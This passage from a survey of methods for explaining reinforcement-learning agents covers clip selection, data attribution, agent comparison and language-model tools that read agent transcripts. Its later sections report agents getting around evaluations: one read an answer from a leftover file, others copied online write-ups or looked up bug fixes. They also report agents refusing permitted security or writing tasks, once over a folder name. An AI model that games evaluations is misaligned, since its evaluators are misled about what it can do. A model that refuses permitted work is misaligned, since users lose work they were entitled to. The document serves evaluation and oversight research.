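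Here d is the change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the run and T the length of the episode. Guo and colleagues use the opposite sign, so lower scores are better in their paper. If random actions in 10 of 200 steps produce half the largest possible change, the score is log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3. If it takes 40 steps to produce the same change, the score is about 0.9.

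Because the test uses only the longest run, it can leave out the most important step. For example, it would use ten moderately important steps in a row and leave out a single decisive move at the top of the stairs.

EDGE had the best fidelity in all three main test games, ahead of several other methods of explaining a prediction model. Guo and colleagues report that some methods explained their prediction model well but still did badly on the fidelity test, so a good explanation of the model was not always a good explanation of the agent.

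### Learning which steps don't matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, built the experiment into the method itself. They leave the original agent as it is and train a second one, the mask, which has only two options at each step. It can let the original agent act, or it can replace the action with a random different one. Its aim is to interfere as often as possible without changing the expected total reward:

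minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask leaves the agent alone there.

In *Pong*, the paddle can move at random while the ball flies towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the paddle. In a *StarCraft II* game that the agent won, the mask marked the early decisions about what to build as critical and the final attack as unimportant. The enemy army was gone by then, and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without further orders.

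The absolute value in the formula matters most for weak agents. A mask trained only to keep the reward high could replace an agent's mistakes with random actions, which may well be better, and so treat the mistakes as unimportant. When Cheng and colleagues tried this alternative on four weaker agents, it identified the critical steps less accurately. In the board game *Breakthrough*, the alternative mask changed the expected reward by 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask. *RICE* (2024) nevertheless returns to a simpler design that uses a standard training algorithm and adds a bonus for every step the mask randomises. It then uses the mask to choose important states from which the agent can resume training.

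Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original agent's by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mask that never interfered would produce no difference. Cheng and colleagues included a term in the training objective to encourage interference, but they list its weight as zero for five of the ten games, including the pole-balancing game *CartPole*, where the difference was 0.00%.

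The fidelity tests are more convincing. StateMask had the highest score in all ten games. Cheng and colleagues also used each method to pick the most important 10% of steps, made the agent act at random in those steps, and measured the change in its win rate over 500 games. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, for six of the games.

| Game | EDGE | State value | Highest minus mean Q-value | StateMask |
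|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| *You Shall Not Pass* (running past an opponent) | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| *Connect 4* | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| *DouDizhu* (a card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| *StarCraft II* | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |
| *Breakthrough* | −6.5 | −18.0 | −18.9 | −88.7 |

The table has no column for steps picked at random, but the −0.4 in *Pong* shows that randomising the actions in a tenth of the steps can do almost no harm, so the choice of steps matters a great deal in that game. In other games the advantage of StateMask is small, and it can disappear when more steps are randomised. When 30% of the steps in *You Shall Not Pass* were randomised, StateMask and both value-based methods each lowered the win rate by about 62 points.

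The table also doesn't show how well HIGHLIGHTS would have performed. Cheng and colleagues cite it as a source for the state-value column, but HIGHLIGHTS doesn't rank states by state value. The highest Q-value minus the mean, which Huang and colleagues used, is closer to its method, but several of the agents had no Q-values, so the researchers had to approximate them.

This test favours StateMask, because StateMask learns where random actions do harm and the test measures the harm done by random actions. For a more independent test, Cheng and colleagues took agents from halfway through training and trained them further, starting from the steps that each method had chosen. In *Pong*, the win rate rose by 13.6 points with StateMask, 12.0 with the Q-value measure and less than 6 with the other two. In *Breakthrough*, all four methods produced gains of between 66 and 69 points. Much of the gain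 in *Breakthrough* may have come from the extra training, since a better choice of steps should have given one method a clearer lead.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a good step and a bad one can cancel out. If the courier robot takes a shortcut that gains 5 points and later a detour that loses 5, the mask can randomise both without changing the total. Both would seem unimportant, even though the owner would want to know about them.

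The two methods also need different kinds of access. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides methods of this kind into those that learn from stored trajectories, such as EDGE, and those that interact with the environment, such as StateMask. Training StateMask's mask took 20,000 steps in *Pong* but 80 million in *StarCraft II*. An owner with a log of one failed delivery can't use either method, because EDGE needs thousands of other episodes and StateMask requires running the robot again.

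### Tracing a decision to training data

Even if an experiment shows that the turn at the doorway decided the delivery, the owner may still want to know why the robot turns that way. Part of the answer lies in its training. Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a way to find it in 2023, for agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, describe the method and tried to reproduce its results. It has five steps:

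1. Use a neural network to turn each training trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. Group similar trajectories into clusters.
3. Combine the lists into a single description of the whole dataset, and do the same for the dataset without each cluster.
4. Train a new agent on each reduced dataset.
5. For the decision in question, find the new agents that choose a different action. Attribute the decision to the cluster that those agents lacked. If there are several, prefer the one whose removal changed the description of the dataset least.

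In a 7×7 gridworld, the method grouped 60 trajectories into ten clusters. Some had an obvious theme, such as falling into lava or reaching the goal in the top right corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that removing a cluster from the training data changed about 7% of the agent's actions on average, close to the 8% in the original paper. The agent trained on all the trajectories gave the starting position a value of 0.307, while agents trained without one of the clusters gave it values between 0.287 and 0.305. The cluster with the largest effect on this value also received half of the attributions.

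The results were less consistent elsewhere. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, removing one cluster cut the starting value from 3.57 to 2.01, the largest drop, yet the method attributed no decisions to that cluster. In *Q\*bert*, removing a cluster raised the starting value, which contradicts the claim that an agent trained on all the data will have the highest starting value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to write most of the code themselves, and their *Seaquest* results differed from the original ones. They also could not support the claim that people can identify which trajectories influenced a decision, because the original study was too limited.

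A bigger problem is that redundant data can hide influence. Suppose the courier robot learned to keep left at the doorway from two clusters of crashes, one on the ground floor and one upstairs, and either would have been enough. Removing just one cluster changes nothing, because the robot still learns from the other. Both clusters would therefore appear irrelevant, even though the robot needed at least one of them to learn to keep left. The small changes in the gridworld could mean that most clusters were irrelevant or that they duplicated each other, and removing one cluster at a time can't show which.

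Removing combinations of clusters would solve this, but it would require training many more agents. Removing ten clusters one at a time takes ten new agents, testing every pair would take another 45, and there are over 1,000 possible combinations. These counts exclude repeats, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated each experiment five times because training involves chance.

### Shorter segments and several objectives

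In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) argue that attributing a decision to a whole trajectory may be too vague, because a single trajectory can contain several kinds of behaviour. They attribute actions to shorter segments instead.

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) also use segments, but for agents with more than one objective. One of their agents controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that should run fast but save energy, and the user sets the weight of each objective. For each choice of weights, they recorded 25 episodes of the trained agent, cut them into overlapping segments of 20 steps and grouped the segments into clusters. They then trained a smaller copy of the agent on all the segments, and further copies with one cluster left out each time. With equal weights, the copies earned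 the following rewards.

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Cluster 0 contains small, slow hops, so it makes sense that a copy of the robot trained without them runs faster and uses more energy. Cluster 2 contains long, fast strides, and removing it has the opposite effect. But Rajapakse and colleagues also describe cluster 1 as long, fast strides, and removing it makes the robot faster. The explanation therefore fits only two of the three clusters.

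When the reward for speed had three times the weight of the reward for saving energy, removing any one of six clusters changed neither reward by more than 5%. Redundancy could explain this too. The method did better with a four-legged robot that had to travel both north and east, with northward travel weighted more heavily. Removing segments in which the robot moved north quickly cut its northward reward from 2,385 to 939, while removing segments in which it stood still made almost no difference.

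TREX shows which behaviours a copy of the agent must be trained on to strike a similar balance between objectives. It doesn't identify the experiences that shaped the original agent, because its segments come from the agent's behaviour after training. The copies also don't always match the original. For a swimming robot with most of the weight on saving energy, the original agent scored 51 for speed, while the copy trained on all the segments scored 70. That difference is about as large as the biggest effect of removing a cluster.

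### Replaying a driving agent's mistakes

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, avoid both copies and retraining by using an agent simple enough to replay its learning exactly. It drives a simulated car and stores its Q-values in a table. After each step it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward is r, the next state is s′, α sets the size of the adjustment and γ discounts future reward. Irfan and colleagues logged every adjustment, so they could replay the log with some adjustments left out or altered and see what table the agent would have ended up with.

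The researchers studied bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. One replay skipped these experiences. Another kept them but removed the penalties, to separate the effect of the events from that of the penalties. The full task was a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked car and a pedestrian. The trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and neither altered agent reached it from any of them.

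Removing only the penalties could do more damage than removing the bad experiences themselves. In an earlier training stage about pedestrians, the trained agent succeeded 34 times out of 40. It succeeded 32 times without the bad experiences, but only 10 times when it kept them without the penalties. The agent still earns reward for moving forward when it makes an unpunished mistake, so it may learn to repeat the mistake. In three simpler stages, neither change made much difference.

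Irfan and colleagues then examined 47 decisions that an altered agent made shortly before failing, all of which the trained agent would have made differently. For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that the trained agent needed to avoid the mistake. In 46 cases, removing such a group or its penalties made the trained agent choose the same action as the altered agent. The median group contained a single experience. Searching for groups also reduces the problem of redundancy, since several similar crashes can count together.

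One explanation concerned why the agent braked and steered left at a junction instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead in the same state and left the road. The agent preferred braking by 6.14 points. Without the mistake in episode 435, it would have preferred going straight by 1.49. If it had made the mistake but received no penalty, it would still have preferred braking, but by only 0.48.

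As a check, Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log, and the decision never changed. This is expected when each state has its own entry in a table. In a harder check, they removed ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state. This changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so the bad experiences weren't always the only ones that mattered.

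In another test, the altered agent drove up to the decision and the trained agent then took over. The trained agent reached the goal in three of nine cases. In the other six, it took over too late to keep the car on the road. It reached the goal in none of the nine cases when the experiences identified as the explanation had been removed.

Many of the agent's decisions on the full task were close, with a median gap of 0.009 between its two best actions, which may be why a single experience was so often enough to change them. The bad experiences also made up 22% of the adjustments in the part of the full task that the researchers replayed, and they did not test whether removing as many ordinary experiences would have done similar damage. A fixed log also leaves out the different roads an agent would have explored, and the different mistakes it would have made, if it had really learned without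 those crashes. Most of the explanations concern situations that the trained agent seldom got into. In 140 comparisons between a successful drive and a failed one, it passed through the state in question only 38 times.

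## Letting the viewer's question decide what is shown

Irfan and colleagues explained why their driving agent braked and steered left at the junction instead of accelerating straight ahead. Someone who wondered why it hadn't steered right would need a different answer, perhaps from a different episode of training. Some researchers think all good explanations compare what happened with an alternative in this way. People who ask why something happened usually mean "why this rather than that?", even if they don't say the second half.

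*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks why their barn caught fire. "Because there was oxygen in it" is true but useless, since the neighbours' barns also contained oxygen and didn't burn. The owner wants to know what happened only in this barn, such as a lit cigarette landing in the hay. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and changing the foil can change which cause answers the question.

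If this is right, a moment in a log is important only in relation to a question. For example, the clip of the courier robot keeping left at the stair edge is essential if the viewer asks why it didn't go straight on, because it would have fallen down the stairs. The same clip is no use if the viewer asks why the robot didn't keep right, since both actions are worth 8 and the choice between them doesn't matter. A method that scores moments before anyone has asked a question therefore has to rely on a guess about what the viewer wants to know.

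### How do two agents differ?

Separate summaries can make two very different agents look alike, so the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm in Amitai and Amir's *I Don't Think So* searches for moments where the agents would act differently. It needs a simulator and both agents' Q-values.

1. Run one agent, the leader, and check at every step what the other agent would do in the same state.
2. When their choices differ, let the other agent carry on alone for a few steps and record where it goes.
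3. Return to the point of disagreement and continue with the leader.
4. Score each disagreement by comparing the states that the two agents reached after the same number of steps.
5. Repeat with the roles swapped, because the leader determines which situations come up.
6. Show the highest-scoring disagreements, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

The score is

importance = |V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state)|

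where V adds together both agents' values for a state, after rescaling each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. Comparing the last states avoids a false alarm when, for example, two cars overtake on different sides and end up in the same place.

Suppose one courier robot keeps left at a doorway and another keeps right and hits the frame. If the robots value the first outcome at 0.9 and 0.8, and the second at 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. But if each robot values its own outcome at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, both totals are 1.2 and the score is zero. The score is therefore high when both agents agree that one of them ended up worse off. It can miss a conflict of preferences, such as when one car gives up speed for safety and another gives up safety for speed, although Amitai and Amir mention this choice as a reason for comparing agents.

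In the first study, 74 people judged which of two *Frogger* agents was the better player. The pairs were drawn from three agents, which averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreements between the agents judged significantly more accurately than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which it hopped between logs.

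However, the two groups also saw different video formats. DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents on the screen together, starting from the same situation, while HIGHLIGHTS showed each agent separately. Showing both agents together in randomly chosen situations might also have helped, but the study didn't test this.

The second study's results were less clear. Its 45 participants compared driving agents with different reward functions and judged which agent showed more of each trait. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS on one pair (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly, on one question about the other pair. In its clips, a car rewarded for keeping its distance had an empty lane ahead, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate.

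*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) compares agents without clips, by approximating each policy with logical rules and measuring how far the rules differ in form and in meaning. In one environment, agents trained for the same task had policies nearly as different as those of adversaries. Such a measure can reveal an unexpected difference, but a viewer would still need examples to see what the difference looks like in practice.

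### Did the update help?

The old and new versions of an agent can be compared in the same way. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this with people who had corrected the agent themselves and so might assume it had improved.

The agent moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants marked the actions they disagreed with, and the system proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections. Three groups then watched the old and new versions of the agent side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the board they had just corrected, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A fourth group was only notified of each update and couldn't reject it. The analysis covered 280 people.

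Some updates made the agent worse on average across 18 boards. People who saw the largest difference made the right choice in 72.7% of these cases, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected (p = 0.0002). The second group accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. They were good at judging whether the agent had improved on the board they saw, but its performance on that board poorly predicted its performance on the others.

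Showing the largest difference could also mislead viewers. If an update helped a little on most boards but failed badly on one, they would see only the failure. The method needs a reward function to calculate the scores. In this study, the researchers told participants what everything was worth, but a real user's preferences may be unknown.

### What if it had acted otherwise?

*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) adapts DISAGREEMENTS to a single agent and calls the result contrastive highlights. At every step, the algorithm makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its usual policy for a few more steps, and then returns to the original state. It ranks the moments by how much the value the agent assigns to the final state of the real path differs from the value it assigns to the final state of the alternative path. The viewer sees both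 paths in the same video.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) renamed the method COViz and tested it more fully. They chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative, but it isn't always the one a viewer would ask about. At the stair edge, the courier robot's second-best action is as good as its best one, so the video would never show it falling. Amitai and colleagues note that the algorithm could use the worst action instead, or let the user choose, but they leave this to future work.

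Changing a single action may also make little difference. When the researchers selected states by the gap between Q-values, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two videos were almost identical.

The videos show what would have happened, but viewers have to work out for themselves why the agent preferred one outcome to the other. Reward decomposition helps with this by splitting the expected reward according to its source. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each source c and chooses the action with the highest total:

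Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

For the courier robot at the doorway, the split might look like this:

| Action | Deliveries | Time | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 10 | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| Keep right | 6 | −3 | −15 | −12 |

Damage accounts for 15 points of the 20-point difference between the two actions, so the owner can see that the robot keeps left mainly to avoid hitting something. The numbers are still the robot's own estimates, and the owner can't tell from them how it recognises a doorway. As *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out, designers also have to build the agent and its reward function with decomposition in mind, which rules out this method for most existing agents.

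Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) had already combined reward decomposition with HIGHLIGHTS in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They found that showing people the split rewards helped them identify an agent's priorities more than replacing frequent states with HIGHLIGHTS states did.

Amitai and colleagues combined it with COViz. They trained three driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants judged which of two rewards each agent prioritised. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types that explained individual decisions. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

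| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either method alone in both studies. But reward decomposition alone showed bars only for the action the agent chose, and the combination added bars for the second-best action. Some of the improvement may have come from these extra bars rather than the video. If so, the results would still support the idea that people learn from contrasts, but they would be weaker evidence for COViz.

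People didn't necessarily like the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, with one calling it too confusing.

### When does it do this?

With COViz and DISAGREEMENTS, the researchers decide in advance what kind of question the viewer has. Other systems let viewers ask about particular actions or situations. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes one that answers questions in set forms, such as when a robot will take a certain action. It looks for a logical expression that covers most of the relevant states and turns it into a sentence. If the owner asked when the courier stops, the answer might be "when a person is ahead or the lift is closed". One sentence can describe many situations, but only in terms a programmer has defined.

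*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) presents methods for summarising the behaviour of a team of agents and answering questions about it. In its test of the summaries, people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for a baseline from which they had to infer how the agents cooperated.

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, give the viewer clips instead of sentences. They first tried letting people type whatever they wanted to see, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too ambiguous to search for. The final system uses menus:

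1. An expert defines yes-or-no properties, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and a program labels every state in a library of recordings.
2. The user chooses how the clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between.
3. The system translates these choices into a formula of temporal logic, which describes how properties change over time.
4. It reads through a recording until it reaches the end of a matching stretch, then reads backwards to find the start.

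For example, a user might want to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car and stay behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The formula is

lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". The menus for the driving simulator allow 30,000 different queries. Amitai and colleagues collected their recordings by running the agent in a simulator, but the search doesn't use Q-values or anything else from inside the agent. It could therefore run on old logs, as long as someone can label the states.

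Most people could use the menus after about ten minutes of training. Forty recruits then took a test of six questions with four options each. On four of the questions, around 90% answered correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

A second study tested whether the system helped people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault, suggested what might trigger it and then investigated, eight with ASQ-IT and five with a set of 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. By the end, four of the eight ASQ-IT users had identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. If the two systems were equally good, a difference at least this large in ASQ-IT's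 favour would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

The interviews give a better idea of why queries might help. One ASQ-IT user suspected the right trigger, searched for clips of it and saw the car start to lose control. They then searched for cars in other lanes, and tested and rejected the idea that lane 2 alone was responsible. HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't run such checks. Three of them had the right trigger among their first guesses but gave it up for a vaguer answer, and one complained that watching 100 more videos wouldn't help rule anything out. However, one of the paper's authors conducted all the interviews, which may have influenced how people used and rated the systems.

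### Why does it have this habit?

Some patterns can't be seen in a single clip. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Nothing is wrong with the song, so no individual choice needs explaining, but the service's operators would urgently want to know why it plays the song so often.

Rachum and colleagues propose to define a behaviour as a function that takes a policy and returns a number:

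m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, an analyst could collect situations where the car is close behind another and average the probability that it will do anything except slow down. Unlike the yes-or-no properties in ASQ-IT, this measure allows for degrees. A similar measure for flattery in a language model could use the probability that the model responds to objections with "You're right to push back".

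The number can include a contrast. To ask why the courier robot keeps left at the doorway more than in the corridor, its owner could define

m(π) = π(left | doorway) − π(left | corridor)

If the shares of actions in its log reflect its policy, this is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The question is then why m is so high.

*BXRL* doesn't answer that question, because it implements no explanation method. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to answer it. One would look for the training experiences that pushed m up or down, another would divide m among the features the agent observes, and the third would search for the smallest change to the policy that brings m to a chosen level. They also built a driving simulator for such work and defined an example measure from six hand-picked situations in which the car's action led to a crash two steps later. They tracked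 this measure during training but didn't test whether anyone could explain its value.

Choosing the situations is difficult. If overtaking is measured by whether a car pulls out 20 metres behind another, a car that waits until 10 metres will score low even though it overtakes just as often. The measure may also count absurd things a policy does in situations it would never get into. Overtaking takes several actions at different times, so a good measure would have to combine them. Rachum and colleagues believe these problems are solvable, but the solutions would be much more complicated than their examples.

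### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Viewers can't ask about something they don't suspect. An owner who doesn't know that the courier's route passes a staircase won't search for clips of it. HIGHLIGHTS would show the staircase anyway, provided the robot's Q-values are right.

The ASQ-IT study doesn't test this objection, because the researchers told participants that the car had a fault and showed it to them twice. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users named the right trigger in their first guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. The groups are too small to show that HIGHLIGHTS gave people better ideas, but the result doesn't suggest that queries did. One ASQ-IT user also became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which the researchers attributed to confirmation bias. Users can also ask only what the menus allow, so the expert who writes the menus has to anticipate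 what people will want to know. Users of the driving version wanted to search by speed and by distance from other cars, but couldn't.

One reply is that viewers can supply a general question and leave the system to find the particulars. Someone who asks how two agents differ doesn't need to know where to look, because DISAGREEMENTS searches for the differences. The experiment by Solomon and colleagues supports this reply. People who saw the board the system picked as most revealing rejected a much larger share of harmful updates than people who saw the board they had corrected. But a comparison can't expose a fault that both agents share. If the old and new versions of the courier robot both drive down the stairs, they don't disagree there, so the comparison won't show the viewer that moment.

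Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression of the agent, then using queries to investigate anything odd. They didn't test this combination, but it seems sensible because the two methods have different weaknesses. They also suggest that a language model could turn ordinary questions into formal queries. That would make it easier for an owner to ask about the stairs, but the owner would still have to think of them first.

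## Letting a language model pick out what matters in an agent's transcript

A language model can turn an owner's question into a formal query, but it can also read the log itself, in which case even a vague question may be enough. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the research lab Transluce that does this. The researchers loaded transcripts of GPT-4o attempting computer-security puzzles and asked whether the agent had ever done anything completely irrelevant to the task. The tool returned ten examples. In one, the agent had got stuck and started writing about "chestnut facts" and "ultrabrook ideals", phrases nobody would have thought to include in a menu.

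Most methods for game-playing agents don't work on transcripts. A language-model agent's state is all the text it has received and written so far, so the same state almost never occurs twice and counting visits doesn't help. There are also usually no Q-values, which HIGHLIGHTS needs to rank states.

### Why searching for words isn't enough

A keyword search costs much less to run than a language model, but it can miss relevant passages. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by government and independent evaluators. Their agents had scored unexpectedly badly on security challenges. When the researchers read a few transcripts by hand, they found that agents had refused key steps, often calling them too dangerous. The researchers then searched all the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search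 found a few cases but missed some clear refusals, because models refuse in many different ways.

The best argument for using a language model to read the transcript is that it may recognise an important event, such as a refusal, in words that nobody anticipated. It can be enough to describe to the model what the event means, whereas the designer of a formula or keyword list has to decide in advance what the event will look like in the log.

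Dubois and colleagues still recommend that people read some transcripts first. They suggest reading a few in full and only the start and end of others. They also suggest checking for successful runs with suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

### Docent: from reading to experiment

Docent, the Transluce tool, has four functions:

1. **Summarise.** A language model lists the main steps of a run, including mistakes and surprises, with links to the transcript.
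2. **Search.** The user describes a pattern in ordinary words, and a model looks for it in every transcript.
3. **Cluster.** A large model proposes categories for the search results, and a smaller one sorts the results into them.
4. **Intervene.** The user goes back to a saved point in a run, changes something the agent wrote or received, and lets the agent continue.

The last function allows the same kind of experiment as the replays of game-playing agents, except that a person chooses the change instead of making the agent act at random.

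Meng and colleagues used Docent on InterCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recover a hidden piece of text from a file system. GPT-4o made five attempts at each of 79 tasks, and 68.6% of the attempts succeeded. Meng and colleagues asked Docent to cluster the reasons the agent got stuck, noticed that many involved missing tools, and then clustered the tools the agent had tried to use. When they installed 14 software packages and gave the agent network access, the success rate rose to 78%.

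In its headline, Transluce credits the packages alone, but at least one task needed the network, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. Either way, more than nine points of what looked like a gap in the agent's ability came from its environment.

Meng and colleagues examined by hand the eleven remaining tasks that the agent had failed on all five attempts, and found that four were faulty. In one, the agent had to name the owner of an internet address, but the owner had changed since the answer key was written. The agent solved five of the other seven with some help. In one, it needed only a reminder to look at a file called "hidden", which suggests that it had been close. In another, the researchers had to search online for the hiding place before they could give a useful hint. That success is much weaker evidence of what the agent can do, because a big enough hint would make almost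 any task solvable.

Two other experiments tested specific explanations. On Cybench, a harder security benchmark, a search for "unintended shortcuts" found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the answer from a configuration file accidentally left in the file system. When the researchers removed the answer from what the agent saw, it failed ten times in a row. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful requests, Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after seeing a folder named "harmful_tools" in an error message. When the researchers changed the folder name to "tools", Claude no longer refused. In both cases, the intervention gave good evidence for the cause suggested by the search.

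These are hand-picked successes, and Meng and colleagues report no overall accuracy. They admit that Docent's summaries often contain false positives.

### Making the findings checkable

Many people now ask a coding agent to do this kind of analysis. The agent may write a program to select transcripts, send them to a language model and draw conclusions from the answers. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such an agent can misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that suit a misleading story, and readers can't see these problems in the final report.

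Transluce's solution is to have the coding agent write the analysis as an explicit plan with two kinds of step. A query step selects, groups or combines data the same way every time. A reading step sends the results to a language model with a written prompt. According to Transluce's documentation, each row of a query's results leads to one call to the model, so a query that returns 100 transcripts produces 100 separate readings. A second query can gather those readings into a single row, which the model can then group into categories in one more call.

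In Transluce's example, the user wants to know how often agents cheat on SWE-rebench, a software-engineering benchmark. The plan selects 200 successful runs in order of ID number, and GPT-5.5 reads each one and rates how suspicious it is. The user can inspect the selection and the full prompt. If they have set the tool to require approval, they can also cancel the readings before any begin. Afterwards, they can follow the citations from each claim to the source text.

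A plan like this makes a biased selection much harder to hide, because a reviewer can see that the 200 runs came from the top of a list and not from a search for embarrassing examples. Invented evidence is also easier to catch, since the reviewer can check the cited passage. *Transect*, a tool by Pilditch and colleagues for long evaluations, similarly links its findings to the transcript turns they came from.

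Citations don't show what the model overlooked. They also don't always lead directly to the transcript. Transluce notes that a reading can cite only the material passed directly into it, so a conclusion drawn from 100 summaries can cite the summaries but not the transcripts behind them. To reach those transcripts, a reviewer has to trace the conclusion back through the plan.

A checkable finding can also be incomplete. Transluce gives an example on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a careers page. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and Docent traced the drop to time-outs. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, against 29% for the older one. Anyone can verify those percentages, but some of the runs that timed out might have failed anyway. Repeating those runs with a longer limit would show how many still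 fail.

### Finding agents that cheat

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) has used language models to look for cheating in its own past evaluations. People can't read every transcript, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss cheating because it is infrequent.

The tool uses a template containing the transcript, some background on the task, and categories of cheating with examples. CAISI gives this template to three reviewer models, averages their confidence scores, and reports the cases that reach a threshold.

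On Cybench, the tool found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task with the help of an online solution, and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a published write-up of the challenge and submitted the answer in it. CAISI found no such cases for about ten other models, including several versions of Claude and DeepSeek. It also gives examples from SWE-bench Verified, where agents have to fix real past bugs in public software, and some looked up the code instead of working out the fix themselves.

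The Cybench counts don't reliably show which models cheat most, because CAISI ran some models more often than others, giving them more chances to cheat. The counts are still valuable because the scores alone would not have revealed the cheating. CAISI recommends that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, close the loopholes they find and state clearly what agents may do. CAISI reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it later contributed its experience to the guide by Dubois and colleagues.

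### Traits that appear only across thousands of runs

Some habits can't be seen in any single run, such as the music service's habit of playing one song too often. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (September 2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues looked for such habits in 345,667 public trajectories from 21 benchmarks. They wanted to know whether models have stable traits, meaning ways of acting and writing that persist across tasks and differ between models.

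Zhao and colleagues excluded most of the trajectories from their analysis. They removed 63,485 from models they weren't studying, 18,294 that recorded only a result, and tens of thousands that were too short. After further filtering, they took at most 30 for each combination of model, type of task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models.

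The researchers then used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to label what the agent was doing at each of 947,383 steps. The model had to choose up to three short quotes from each step and assign each quote to a category such as planning, reasoning or executing. From these labels, the researchers calculated 211 features, such as how often planning follows reasoning. They added 107 features of the agents' language, mostly from standard word counts.

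Before looking for traits, they used a statistical model to remove the average effect of each task and harness. A feature then had to pass three tests:

- **Stability.** The researchers split each model's runs on a task into random halves, and the averages of the two halves had to be strongly correlated across models and tasks (at least 0.7, after a correction for the smaller samples).
- **Consistency.** Models that scored high on one task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
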